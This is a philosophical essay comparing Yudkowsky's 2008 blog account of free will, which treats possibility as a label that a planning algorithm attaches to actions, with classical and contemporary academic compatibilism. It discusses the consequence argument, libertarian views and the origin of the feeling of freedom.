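# Yudkowsky's Account of Free Will Compared with Academic Compatibilism

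## The free will dispute and the essays of 2008

Free will is the kind of control over one's choices that makes an act "up to" the person who performs it. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what this control is, whether people have it, and whether anyone could have it if earlier events determine all later ones. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published a series of blog essays arguing that the puzzle disappears once one understands which mental process produces the feeling of choice. By then, academic philosophers had spent centuries working on another solution, compatibilism, whose conclusions look much like Yudkowsky's.

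The dispute concerns determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. Determinism does not imply that anyone could predict the future, or that things would turn out the same whatever people did, since what people do affects the outcome.

*The Ultimate Source* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a woman standing outside a burning orphanage. She is afraid of the fire, thinks of the children inside, hesitates, and then runs in and carries out a toddler. If determinism is true, the state of the world a thousand years ago and the laws of nature together determined that she would run in. Did she do it of her own free will?

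Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. It does not imply that determinism is true or false. Incompatibilism is the view that determinism would rule free will out. Among incompatibilists, libertarians (unrelated to the political doctrine) hold that we have free will and that it requires determinism to be false, while sceptics hold that we have no free will.

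All of these positions are old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) traces compatibilism back to the Stoic Chrysippus, who thought that causes determine every choice and that an act is still up to you when it results from your own view of the options. Many scholars regard Alexander of Aphrodisias, a commentator on Aristotle, as the first clear libertarian. Spinoza denied free will altogether and thought that morality was better off without it. The compatibilism most relevant to a comparison with Yudkowsky took shape in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries with Hobbes, Locke and Hume. These classical compatibilists argued that the opposite of freedom is constraint, so a locked door would take away the woman's freedom to enter the orphanage, but the causes of her wish to help would not. They also argued that any deeper freedom makes no sense. Locke thought that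 the question whether a man can will what he wills needed no answer, because it assumes that each will is determined by another, without end.

Much of the disagreement is about moral responsibility. A sceptic can accept that the woman deliberated, wanted to help and acted on that wish. But many sceptics deny basic desert, the idea that people deserve praise or blame just for what they did, whatever good the praise or blame would do. Hobbes did not need basic desert, since he justified punishment largely by its power to deter and reform. Many later compatibilists want responsibility to involve more than deterrence and reform, especially since P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", which tied it to attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about how the woman reached her decision and still disagree about whether she had free will.

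Compatibilism is the majority view among academic philosophers, though well short of a consensus. PhilPapers' *Free will*, a results page from a large 2020 survey of philosophers, lists 59.2% of 1,758 respondents as accepting or leaning towards compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% the view that there is no free will. In a narrower set of departments used for comparison with an earlier survey, the compatibilist share rose from 59.1% in 2009 to 62.8% in 2020.

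### Alternative possibilities and the source condition

Saying that the rescue was "up to" the woman may mean that she could have stayed outside. Philosophers call this the condition of alternative possibilities, which requires that a free agent could have done otherwise. It may also mean that the decision came from her, and not from someone or something working through her. This is the source condition, which requires that a free action originate in the agent in the right way. Many philosophers require both conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but some seem to think that free will consists of only one of them.

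Whether something else could have happened and whether an act is a person's own are separate questions. If a random event in the woman's brain tipped her towards the fire, and might equally have tipped her away from it, then something else could have happened, but it is hard to credit her with the rescue. For this reason philosophers usually ask for an *ability* to do otherwise, not just the possibility of a different outcome. If instead she cares about children so much that she was never going to stay outside, many people would call the rescue as much her own as any act can be, though it is doubtful whether she could have done otherwise.

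Determinism raises a separate difficulty for each condition, so a reply that works for one may not work for the other. The best-known difficulty for alternative possibilities is the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen and Carl Ginet developed in the 1960s and 1970s. They argued that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the remote past and the laws of nature, and since neither of those is up to us, our acts are not up to us either. Compatibilists commonly reply that "could" has two readings. On the first, which holds the whole past and the laws fixed, the woman could do only one thing. On the second, she could have stayed outside, because she would have done so if she had chosen to. The two sides disagree about which reading free will requires.

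The source condition raises a worry about where the chain of causes begins. The chain runs through the woman's fear and sympathy, but also back through her upbringing to events before her birth. Aristotle called a man the father of his actions as of his children, and added that a person's character results partly from his earlier choices. This only moves the problem back, because those earlier choices also came from a character. Classical compatibilists thought it was enough that the agent's own strongest desires caused the act. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century critic, thought the cause had to be the person rather than the person's desires. He argued that if some other being had produced the choice, the deed would belong to that being.

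### What Yudkowsky published, and when

Yudkowsky wrote the essays for Overcoming Bias, a blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The essays and their comments later moved to LessWrong, the community site that grew out of his writing on the blog. He published them in two batches, three months apart.

The March essays pose the problem. In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky (2008) starts from the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. He argues that one has to dissolve the question, which means explaining how a mind comes to feel that there is a question until nothing is left to answer. In his view, arguing for yes or no is a mistake, and showing that the two sides disagree about nothing they could ever observe is not enough, because the feeling would remain.

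He then assigns free will as homework, asking the reader to write a "stack trace" (a programmer's term for the record of which procedure called which) of the mental steps that produce the intuitions behind the debate. Arguing that free will exists, that it doesn't, that it is compatible with determinism, or that the concept is incoherent does not complete the assignment. Neither does an evolutionary explanation. For example, someone might propose that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will were more optimistic and so left more descendants, but this would only give a reason for the belief to exist, not explain how a brain generates it.

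In *Righting a Wrong Question*, published on 9 March, Yudkowsky (2008) explains why he expects the exercise to have a solution. He proposes tracing the causes of one's belief in having free will. These will lead either to something real that one has observed or, if the belief comes from confusion, to a mental process that fits the world badly.

This is an attractive way to set up the problem, but the test of success is weak. According to *Dissolving the Question*, any lingering dissatisfaction shows that the work is unfinished, but Yudkowsky concedes that a person can feel finished and be wrong. Another difficulty comes from the academic debate, though it was not aimed at the essays. A sceptic about basic desert could accept a complete account of where the feeling of freedom comes from and remain a sceptic. Some additional argument has to connect the psychology with the question of what people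 deserve.

According to the LessWrong wiki, Yudkowsky originally meant to leave the free will question to his readers as homework, but later found that he had to write out the answer. He gave one reason in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008). He wanted to write about "Friendly AI", his term for artificial intelligence that would be safe and good for people, and he expected someone to object that a machine cannot make choices because it could not have done anything else.

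Yudkowsky answered the homework in a series of essays in June, starting with *Thou Art Physics* (Yudkowsky, 2008) on 6 June. *Timeless Control* followed the next day and *Causality and Moral Responsibility* on 13 June. *Possibility and Could-ness*, the core of the solution, appeared on 14 June. It addresses alternative possibilities by tracing the sense that one could act otherwise to a label that a planning process attaches to actions. *The Ultimate Source*, which addresses the source condition, closed the series on 15 June. The reading list in the LessWrong wiki's *Free will (solution)* also includes several preparatory essays, among them *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* and *Hand vs. Fingers*, which introduce the general method and do not depend on the free will problem.

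Yudkowsky talks of dissolving the question of free will, but his final answer is close to yes. In *The Ultimate Source* he accepts that he has free will "appropriately defined", meaning that he is out of jail, does not yet know what he will decide, and lives in a lawful universe that gave him the emotions and morals whose interaction determines his choice. He adds that he usually avoids the phrase "free will" because other people mean too many different things by it.

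He was also reluctant to call himself a compatibilist. *Thou Art Physics* proposes a new name, "requiredism", for the old view that choice, control and moral responsibility, sensibly understood, need determinism, or at least patches of it. If nothing lawful connected the woman's sympathy with her running into the building, she would hardly control what she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Hume, notes that compatibilists up to the middle of the twentieth century widely assumed that free will requires determinism.

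The difference between Yudkowsky and the compatibilists comes partly from how he describes them. He presents compatibilism as the view that "free will" can be satisfyingly *defined* to fit deterministic physics, which makes it sound like a proposal about a word. Most academic compatibilists think that they are describing a power people really have, and that their critics are mistaken about what it involves.

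### The essays' later standing

The LessWrong wiki describes free will as "one of the easiest hard questions" and says it has been "fully and completely dissolved" on the site, though not all of the site's readers agree. It recommends the problem as an exercise for "aspiring reductionists", people learning to explain things like minds in terms of their parts. The solution is on a separate page, with a warning not to read the essays there before making a serious attempt. By contrast, about three in ten of the philosophers surveyed accept or lean towards libertarianism or the denial of free will.

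The essays were less prominent in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), the book drawn from Yudkowsky's blog. Bensinger's *Mere Reality* gives the contents of the book's fourth part, which includes the free will material. *Dissolving the Question* and two companion pieces from March open a sequence on reductionism. *Thou Art Physics* comes about fifty essays later, among the pieces on quantum physics. The fourth part omits the other four June essays, including the two that contain most of the solution.

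A planning thread from September 2013, *Help us Optimize the Contents of the Sequences eBook*, gives some idea of why. The plan did not then include *The Ultimate Source*, although essays in the plan linked to it 13 times. One commenter, who had just read most of Yudkowsky's posts from 2006 to 2009, advised leaving out both it and *Possibility and Could-ness*. The commenter thought that nothing else in the collection depended on understanding free will, and that Yudkowsky himself discouraged people from simply copying out his answer. So someone who knows the account only from that part of the book has seen the exercise and the start of the solution.

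Published academic discussion of the essays appears to be scarce. Direct criticism comes mostly from readers on the two sites, while more developed objections come from philosophers who were writing about compatibilism in general. In a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness*, Robin Z, who had taken a class on free will, told him that his position "corresponds almost precisely to what we call classical compatibilism". Robin Z had held that view before the class and had since given it up, but allowed that Yudkowsky's version might be sturdier. In another comment that year, on *The Ultimate Source*, a reader who leaned towards denying free will complained that Yudkowsky had defined it as a kind of local control that nobody doubted people have.

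Robin Z's remark raises the question of whether the account adds anything to compatibilism or restates Hobbes and Hume in computer science terms. The complaint about local control raises a separate question, whether the account answers the objections to compatibilism or is open to them too. An explanation of where the feeling of freedom comes from could be new and still not answer those objections.

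## Why determinism seems to push the person aside

People believe they have free will whether or not they do, and Yudkowsky starts from that belief. Someone who proves that free will is impossible still has to explain what goes on in the head of a person who believes in it.

*Dissolving the Question* uses the tree that falls in an empty forest as an example of a finished explanation. Suppose the brain handles a category such as "sound" with something like a small neural network. Its outer units stand for things one can check, such as whether the air vibrates and whether anybody hears anything. A central unit stands for the category and connects the others, a useful shortcut for guessing unseen features from seen ones. When the tree falls, the air vibrates and nobody hears it. This fixes the value of every outer unit but does not settle whether the central unit should be on. Yudkowsky proposes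 that even someone who knows everything about the tree can feel that a question is left over, because that is how the unsettled unit feels from the inside.

He admits that real neurobiology is surely far more complex, so this example only illustrates the kind of explanation he wants. Such an explanation breaks a confusion into steps that are not themselves confusing.

Yudkowsky's account of free will comes in several pieces. The first, about determinism, tries to explain why a person seems to have nothing left to decide if physics determines the future.

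### "Me" and "Physics" as rival causes

In *Thou Art Physics*, Yudkowsky suggests that people who hear that physics determines the future unconsciously form a causal diagram in which "Me" and "Physics" each have an arrow to "Future". The two causes compete, so if physics accounts for the whole future, "Me" contributes nothing. He does not think that anyone holds this as a doctrine, but it makes certain arguments sound reasonable, such as the news story in which a brain scan supposedly shows that your brain, not you, made the choice.

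The corrected diagram puts "Me" inside "Physics". The fear, sympathy and resolve of the woman at the burning orphanage are physical processes that help produce the rescue. Asking whether she or physics did it is like asking whether a hand or its fingers, thumb and palm picked up a cup. The mistake is obvious with the hand because anyone can see that those parts make it up. It is harder to see with a person because there are too many levels of organisation between atoms and a person for anyone to picture how the atoms make up the person. Yudkowsky thinks it takes constant vigilance to keep seeing oneself as a thing within physics.

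He gives no evidence that people think in terms of this diagram, though psychologists have since tested related ideas. His argument against the rivalry is good, but it does not fully answer a more careful version of the worry, which Jaegwon Kim developed in the philosophy of mind. If a physical cause is already enough to move the woman's legs, a mental cause seems to have nothing left to do. A standard reply is that her resolve is part of the physical cause, but many philosophers doubt that mental states simply are physical states, and the comparison with the hand will not persuade them.

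A reader, a. y. mous, objected more directly, granting that a person is a subset of physics but replying that the question was about free will, not about "me" versus physics. I think this is half right. The supposed rivalry between the person and physics is one source of the worry about determinism, but removing it does not remove the others.

### How the past acts through the present

In another version of the worry, the past, rather than physics, seems to push the person aside. In *Timeless Control*, Yudkowsky imagines someone deciding at 7:00 whether to switch on a lamp. People who hear that the outcome was fixed long ago may picture a "Determinator" that sat down at 6:00, wrote in the choice, and separately wrote in the state of the lamp at 7:02. Drawn as a diagram, this picture has one arrow from "Determinism" to the past and another to the future, but none between the past and the future.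 If the world worked like that, holding on to a glass of water would not stop the water from spilling.

The correct diagram is a chain in which the past causes the present and the present causes the future. A subtler mistake is to draw one arrow from the past to the present and another from the past straight to the future, so that the present has no influence on the future. This mistake is tempting because, under determinism, someone could in principle work out the future from the past alone.

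Yudkowsky has two objections to the arrow that skips the present. The first is that the arrow violates locality, the principle that causes act only on their immediate neighbourhood in space and time. The second is that nobody could compute the future from the past, he claims, without also computing something exactly like the present. The objection from locality is stronger, because the second does not hold for every deterministic system. Astronomers can calculate where a planet on an idealised orbit will be in a century without working through the years between. A brain probably allows no such shortcut, but determinism alone does not rule one out.

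A chain of this kind produces what statisticians call screening off. Once you know the middle link, the first link tells you nothing more about the last. If *H* is the woman's history, *N* her state now and *A* her act, then

P(*A* | *N*, *H*) = P(*A* | *N*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of people whose parents taught them to help strangers are resolved to go in when the moment comes, compared with 30% of everyone else. Of those who are resolved, 95% run in, and of those who aren't, 5% do. If we know only the woman's upbringing, we put the chance of a rescue at 86% if she was taught to help strangers and 32% if she wasn't. If we already know that she is resolved, we put it at 95% either way, because her upbringing affects what she does only through her resolve.

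In a real case, *N* has to include her surroundings as well as her brain, since a friend who set out ten minutes ago may be about to grab her arm. Under determinism, a complete description of the world a thousand years ago, together with the laws, already determines the act, so a description of her brain adds no information either. We therefore cannot show from information alone that the causal path to the act passes through her.

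The direction of the causal arrows shows this. If we changed her resolve at the moment of decision and left the past as it was, the rescue would not happen. If we changed the past but kept the present exactly as it was, the rescue would still happen. Yudkowsky relies on this kind of imagined change when he says that the whole day was determined at 6:30 and also that the water would not have spilled if you had not dropped the glass. He accepts that nobody can observe such counterfactuals, which he treats as mathematical properties of a causal diagram.

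This fully answers the fear that deliberation makes no difference, and the answer is old. Chrysippus faced the "lazy argument" that a sick man need not call a doctor, since fate has already settled whether he will recover. He replied that fate may have settled that the man will recover *by* calling the doctor.

However, the past still fixes the woman's present state, and if that state fixes her act, then the past fixes her act too. Van Inwagen's consequence argument does not require the past to fix her act directly. He can accept that it does so through her present state and still ask how her act can be up to her when the past is not.

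### Control without changing the future

Yudkowsky also disputes the idea that nobody can control a future that cannot change. A lamp changes if it is off at 7:00 and on at 7:02. But nobody has ever seen the lamp off at 7:02, then looked again at that same moment and seen it on. A moment could change only within a second kind of time, whose own moments could change only within a third. So control has to mean determining what happens at a moment. A person can still change, from one time to another, what would have happened without interference, as when someone stops a rock that was going to roll to the bottom of a hill.

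He then applies the argument to the past. Suppose you saved three toddlers from the orphanage this morning, and someone tells you that the past is fixed, so you cannot have chosen differently and deserve no credit. Nobody would accept this. He asks why a fixed future should take away freedom when a fixed past does not.

The comparison works against people who think that a fact's being fixed is enough to rule out freedom. Most incompatibilists object instead that determinism implies events before your birth had already fixed this morning's choice, whereas the choice is fixed now partly because you made it. That reply belongs to the general debate, and nobody seems to have developed it against this essay. One reader did object that a superintelligence could explain everything in terms of atoms, and that "control" would then vanish. Yudkowsky answered that explaining a thing is different from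 explaining it away. Science showed that there were no gnomes in the haunted mine, but rainbows still exist now that optics has explained them.

### The 1997 version

Yudkowsky held most of this view eleven years before the essays. On 30 January 1997 he posted *Free will: The Answer*, which he called a cognitive analysis, to a mailing list. He began by claiming that everything people say about free will is a by-product of how they think about causes. In ordinary thinking, he wrote, "A caused B" means that B would not have happened without A. You would not have acted as you did without your thoughts, he argued, so your thoughts caused your act, and there is nothing morally wrong with blaming you for it.

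He also diagnosed the opposite intuition. People imagine that the outcome is already written in a "Book of God" and that something adjusts their thoughts to match it. If that were so, the book would be the source of their misdeeds. But he argued that nothing in the brain specifies the outcome apart from the thinking that produces it, and that "WE are the writing". The Determinator he described in 2008 is much the same idea as the Book of God, without the theology.

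The post's test for causes is easy to pass. The rescue would not have happened without the woman's upbringing either, so by the same test her parents are causes too. Someone who denies that causes compete can accept this, but it means that responsibility for an act must require more than being one of its causes. The post also doesn't explain what "could" means, and that explanation became the core of the later solution.

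### Hobbes, Hume and Hobart

Long before Yudkowsky, classical compatibilists denied that a person competes with prior causes to determine what the person does. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defines liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion. Water running down a channel has liberty because nothing blocks it, but it also runs by necessity. Voluntary acts are likewise both free and necessary, since they come from the person's will, which comes from a chain of causes that Hobbes traces back to God. A man who throws his goods overboard for fear that the ship will sink acts freely, since he could refuse if he wanted to. A sick man who cannot leave his bed lacks the power to move rather than the liberty.

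Hobbes thought freedom belongs to the person, never to the will. In a line Russell quotes in *The Free Will Problem*, Hobbes accepts the liberty "that I can do if I will" but calls "I can will if I will" absurd. A century later, Hume defined liberty as a power to act or not to act as one's will determines, and thought everyone has it except prisoners in chains.

Yudkowsky's version requires more than Hobbes's. The physics Yudkowsky has in mind includes weighing options, imagining outcomes and resisting temptation, and the water in Hobbes's example does none of these. Yudkowsky also tries to explain why people see a conflict between determinism and free will, though he had a close predecessor here too.

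Writing as R. E. Hobart, the American philosopher Dickinson S. Miller argued in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (1934) that free will strictly implies determination. He did not claim that determinism is true, and he allowed that there might be small undetermined swerves, but he held that any such swerve is a loss of freedom. Yudkowsky's requiredism, which holds that free will requires at least "patches" of determinism, is nearly the same thesis.

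Hobart based his argument on praise and blame. When people reproach themselves with "How selfish of me!" or "How thoughtless!", they trace the act to a trait they had at the time. Likewise, to call someone good because of a brave act is to treat the act as a product of the person's goodness. The libertarian wants to keep these judgements but says that a free act does not simply result from character. Hobart replied that such an act would then not show what the person is like. He compared an undetermined volition to the work of "a freakish demon" and to a man's legs suddenly carrying him where he did not want to go.

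Hobart also explained the error as a lack of "analytical imagination", the trained ability to see that the parts of a thing, working together, are the thing. He retold a story about a German pastor who showed his villagers a locomotive and explained every part of it. They nodded, and then asked whether there wasn't a horse inside. In his view, libertarians do the same when they put a second self inside the person to do the deciding, and forget that the second self will need analysing too. Hobart made this point 74 years before Yudkowsky made it with hands and atoms. Yudkowsky adds the specific proposal about a causal diagram with the person in the wrong place.

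### Can chance add control?

Much of the argument for requiredism relies on a contrast between lawful order and "utter chaos", but laws can also be probabilistic. If the woman's sympathy had made the rescue 95% likely, it would still largely explain what she did, and we could still learn something about her character from the act. When one reader of *Timeless Control* assumed that an undetermined future must be random, another replied that completely determined or completely random was a false dichotomy.

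Yudkowsky also argues that even if free will acted from outside physics, the two together would form a "Grand System" that fully determined the future. This changes the meaning of "determine". Because the system includes everything, including people's choices, it trivially settles what happens. Libertarians deny that earlier states of the system fix later ones, and the argument does not show that they do.

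Reliable control therefore does not require strict determinism. The harder question for libertarians is whether indeterminism could ever improve control. A commenter on *Thou Art Physics* suggested that people may feel free because they are complex indeterministic machines, and complained that Yudkowsky's solution does not address this possibility. A reply in the comments gave a short version of Hobart's answer, that indeterminism would at most leave you unable to control yourself.

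Whether that is true depends on where chance enters the decision. In two-stage models, chance affects which options come to mind, and the person then chooses among them based on reasons. Defenders of this idea on LessWrong have pointed to computer programs that use a random number generator when they need one and otherwise run normally. For example, when two devices on a network transmit at once and garble each other's messages, each waits a random time before trying again, because they would collide again if both waited the same fixed time. An animal that dodges at random is also harder to catch.

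These examples show that randomness need not wreck a rational process, but not that the randomness has to be real. A deterministic program whose numbers have no usable pattern would serve the network and the animal equally well. In a two-stage model, the woman could have done something else with the same past if the thought of the back door might or might not have occurred to her. But she has no more say over which thoughts occur to her than she would under determinism.

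Robert Kane, whose *The Significance of Free Will* (1996) is one of the best-known libertarian accounts, places the chance in the decision itself. Sometimes a person making a decision is torn between two sets of motives. Suppose the woman is trying both to master her fear and to stay safe, and it is undetermined which effort will win. Whichever wins, she will have succeeded at something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Kane compares her to a man who swings his arm down to smash a glass table. If the glass breaks, he broke it, even if it was a matter of chance whether it would break.

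This answers the freakish demon objection, since the act expresses motives the woman has, but it does less well against another objection. Two women could be identical in every respect, including their efforts, up to the moment of choice, and yet one runs in and the other stays outside. Kane can explain why each woman did what she did, but nothing about either of them explains why they differed, and critics call that luck. *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, makes a related point against counting any undetermined outcome as freedom. If quantum noise settled your choice and no amount of reasoning could have altered it, you could have done otherwise "only by luck, not by thinking".

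So requiredism overstates what control needs, but its claim that chance adds nothing to control still stands. A libertarian can reply that the aim is for the person's own effort, rather than the distant past, to settle the choice, and that this was never a demand for more control of the ordinary kind. The dispute then shifts from control to the ultimate origin of the choice.

### Does explaining a belief settle whether it is true?

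One of the first comments under *Thou Art Physics* jokingly asked when Yudkowsky would post the cognitive algorithms that caused him to believe he knew the whole answer. The joke is fair because some process in the brain produces every belief, including the belief that seven and five make twelve. Finding that process does not show that the belief is false. One also has to show that the process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, or that the process relies on a mistake.

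Yudkowsky's diagnosis of "Me" and "Physics" shows that picturing oneself outside the physical world is a bad reason to reject free will. But it does not address better reasons, and Yudkowsky does not show that every argument for incompatibilism depends on this mistaken picture. Academic philosophers have tried this kind of diagnosis too. Boris Kment, for example, has tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the impression that free will cannot exist. If the impression results from reasoning, one can ask which premise is false.

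Explaining a belief does not prove it true either. *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* quotes Yudkowsky and gives his answer to the news story about the brain scan, which is that the brain's deliberation is the person's deliberation. The post then treats the feeling of choosing as good evidence of free will, because the deliberation that produces the feeling also produces the act. In a sequel, *Contra Myself on Free Will*, the same writer reconsiders. A woman who sincerely believes she is psychic is having some experience, but her sincerity does not make "psychic" the right name for it. People who feel free while they deliberate might likewise be mislabelling a real experience.

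Mark Balaguer, a philosopher at California State University, Los Angeles, makes an argument that bears on what would be left after a successful dissolution, though he aimed it at the academic debate and does not discuss Yudkowsky. *The Metaphysical Irrelevance of the Compatibilism Debate* separates the question of what free will is from the question of which kinds of freedom people have. Balaguer imagines that astronomers find an object beyond Pluto, which he calls Wilma, and know its size, composition and orbit. Two linguists then argue about whether the word "planet" covers it. Settling their argument would add nothing to what anyone knows about the solar system.

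Balaguer thinks free will is similar. People plainly have what he calls Humean freedom, the ability to act and choose in line with their desires, and it is plainly compatible with determinism. They may or may not also have libertarian freedom, which requires some decisions to be undetermined and yet under the person's control, with the indeterminacy helping to give the person that control. Deciding which kind of freedom to call "free will" would not tell us which kinds we have. Balaguer regards the question about libertarian freedom as open because he thinks we have no good reason to believe that determinism is true or that it is false.

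Yudkowsky would agree that definitions are not the point. He asks how a brain produces the debate, so Balaguer's argument does not undermine his method. It does count against the idea that a finished stack trace would leave nothing to ask, because one could know exactly why people feel free and still not know whether any of their decisions are undetermined in the way libertarians need. Yudkowsky treats physics as deterministic because he accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If he is right, the physics, rather than the explanation of the feeling, rules out libertarian freedom.

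Balaguer treats moral responsibility the same way. One kind requires only Humean freedom and another requires libertarian freedom, so once we know which freedoms people have, we know which kinds of responsibility they have. He thinks the question of which kind is "really" moral responsibility is then largely about words. This is harder to accept than the case of the planet. Little depends on whether Wilma is a planet, but a court deciding whether to make someone suffer for a crime needs to know which kind of responsibility would justify it, and defining the term doesn't settle that.

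## How a planning algorithm labels actions as possible

The woman at the burning orphanage still seems to have faced two options, and determinism seems to leave her only one, even if she is part of physics and the past acts only through her. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky approaches this problem by asking readers to define "could" without synonyms such as "can" or "able". Anyone can check that there are three apples on a table, but it is much harder to say how to check whether there *could* have been four. He draws his answer from some of the earliest and simplest programs in artificial intelligence, which searched for a way to get from one situation to another.

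### Searching forward from the start

A planner of this kind needs a starting state, a goal state and a set of actions. Each action is a map from states to states: it takes the state before the action and returns the state after it. The program looks for a series of actions that leads from the start to the goal. It can search backwards from the goal, or from both ends at once, but Yudkowsky concentrates on forward chaining, in which the program keeps a growing set of states that it knows how to reach. If *R*₀ contains only the starting state, each round of the search produces

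*R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ ∪ {*a*(*s*) : *s* in *R*ₙ, *a* an action available in *s*}.

The program labels every state in the set "reachable from START", and once it gives the goal that label, it has a plan. Reachability is transitive, so someone who knows how to drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, knows a way from San Jose to Berkeley. Labeling a place reachable doesn't commit anyone to going there, and the driver may never set out for San Francisco if it turns out to lead nowhere useful.

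A planning algorithm must label its primitive actions, the ones it can output directly, as possible before the search begins. It then derives other possibilities from them. For example, if you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock will break the window, then you can break the window. If the planner had to establish that it will in fact take an action before tracing the consequences, it would need the result of the search in order to start searching.

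A good planner also rules out unreachable states. Yudkowsky gives a puzzle with three boards of 24 cells each, where the task is to cover at least one board with 12 dominoes. Someone could try one partial covering of the first board after another and never finish. A cleverer solver colours the cells grey and yellow so that every domino must cover one of each. Only the third board has equal numbers of the two colours, so the other two cannot be covered.

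Yudkowsky proposes that the brain's instinctive planning labels actions "reachable" or "impossible", and that determinism seems to make these labels conflict. People hear that physics allows only one future and take this to mean "all actions except one are impossible". But their own planning still labels several actions "reachable", which feels like being able to do any of them.

### A trip with three routes

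Suppose it is 7:00 and a program has to plan how a traveller will get from home to an office by 10:00. The traveller can take a taxi straight to the office, or walk to the station, arriving at 7:20, and catch a train or a coach.

After one round of search, the reachable set contains home, the station and the office at 9:00 by taxi. The second round adds the office at 9:30 by train and the office at 10:30 by coach. A planner that accepts the first plan that works would stop after one round and order the taxi. One that looks for the best plan must keep searching, and it needs a way to rank the results. In this example, each minute of lateness counts as $2.

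| Route | Fare | Arrival | Minutes late | Fare plus lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | $90 | 9:00 | 0 | $90 |
| Train | $30 | 9:30 | 0 | $30 |
| Coach | $10 | 10:30 | 30 | $70 |

The program outputs "train". Nothing in it is random, so anyone who knew the code, the fares and the timetable could have predicted the output before the program started. But the program arrived at "train" by working out what would follow if it output "taxi" or "coach", though it was never going to output either. If lateness cost only 50 cents a minute, the coach would come to $25 and the same program would choose it.

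Yudkowsky overstates the need to compare options. He says that you can't write a decision algorithm that directly outputs the only action it can possibly output. For one fixed set of inputs you can, because a one-line program that returns "train" gives the same answer as the planner. But the programmer has already done the comparing, and the program will still return "train" when the railway is on strike. A planner also doesn't have to evaluate every option in full. Once it has found the train at $30, it can reject the taxi on the fare alone. A weaker claim is still true: a system that picks an option because it is better than the others has to represent something about the others.

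### Possibility in the map

Yudkowsky concludes that possibility is in the map (a mind's representation of the world) and not directly in the territory (the world itself). He had already argued this about probability. A coin that has landed unseen is either heads or tails, and the 50% describes what the observer knows. Treating the 50% as a property of the coin is an example of what he calls the Mind Projection Fallacy. Similarly, when a brain builds a set of plans to search, the plans feel like paths that exist in the world. He asks which arrangement of quarks would make it true that there could be four apples on the table, and thinks the question is even harder to answer for a world with apples and tables but no agents.

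This seems right about only part of what "possible" means. If the railway has cancelled the train, the program may still label the 9:30 arrival as reachable, and the label will be wrong because of a fact about the railway. Yudkowsky's own definition of "could" depends on such facts, since it requires a chain of actions that *would* lead to the state if you output them. His apples also look less convincing beside a sugar cube. A dry sugar cube would dissolve in water whether or not any agent existed to think so, and its chemistry makes that true. (This is a general point about dispositions, and nobody aimed it at the essay.)

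The claim is stronger if it covers only the fact that several incompatible actions remain open, which is a feature of a search that has not finished. The consequences each action would have are facts about the world, or at least about a good causal model of it.

### Two meanings of "could"

Yudkowsky's test case is a man he calls NonSuicidalGuy, who could step off a cliff. Stepping forward is a primitive action, so the man's planning algorithm labels it reachable, and he would fall if he chose to do it. But his brain will never make that choice, so if determinism is true, it is physically impossible that he will jump, though perhaps only because of a complicated fact about his brain. Yudkowsky accepts both that "I could jump" is true from the man's point of view and that "it is physically impossible for him to jump" is true for all observers, including the man.

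"Could" also commonly means that something has at least a small probability, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time." "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to" means instead that a heart attack is reachable, which is false for most people. The jump, by contrast, is reachable but has no probability. Yudkowsky thinks people confuse the two senses because both usually apply during a decision. Someone who is still evaluating an action has not ruled it out, and so gives it some probability.

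Yudkowsky admits that using "could" for the jump sounds odd and that the word would have to be used carefully to stay consistent. An incompatibilist will say that this sense of "could" is also too easy to satisfy, and van Inwagen's consequence argument is the main attempt to show why.

### Two parts of the feeling of freedom

In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky argues that a person feels free because several actions carry the "reachable" label and she does not yet know which she will take. He adds that she is still judging the consequences by her emotions and morals, and believes nothing will interfere with any of the actions.

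An advantage of this account is that it predicts when the feeling of freedom should be absent. It should be absent for a prisoner considering walking away, who cannot do it, and for someone facing a decision so one-sided that she never feels uncertain. When a person is both able to act and uncertain what she will choose, Yudkowsky thinks the feeling is usually accurate, because it indicates that she is in this condition, not that her choice has no earlier causes.

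The uncertainty requirement implies that if the woman had run into the orphanage without a moment's doubt, she would not have felt free. Yet many people would call that the freest thing she ever did. Perhaps she would have been free without feeling free, but Yudkowsky can't easily say this, because his own definition of free will includes the uncertainty.

### Deliberating without knowing the outcome

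Philosophers of action had worked on both parts of this account before 2008. Tomis Kapitan wrote *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (1986) in response to van Inwagen and others, who held that anyone deliberating between options assumes the choice is still undetermined. If they were right, a determinist would contradict himself whenever he deliberated.

Kapitan imagines a hiker at a fork in the path who regards both branches as open. On Kapitan's analysis, the hiker assumes that he would take a branch if and only if he chose to, and that nothing he believes settles which branch he will take. Neither assumption concerns whether earlier events have settled it. Kapitan suspects that the opposing view appeals to people partly because they confuse *not believing* that the choice is determined with *believing that it is not*.

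Kapitan's example of Nadia in an ice cream shop shows that the first assumption alone is too weak. Nadia knows that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But she dislikes it, expects it to give her a rash, and believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it, so she doesn't regard it as an open option. If an astrologer then convinces her that she is already determined not to choose a particular one of the other 32 flavours, without telling her which, Kapitan thinks she can still sensibly deliberate about all 32. She is hungry, she has likes and dislikes, and she will get a good flavour only by thinking about the choice. This is persuasive, and a determinist is in much the same position with every decision.

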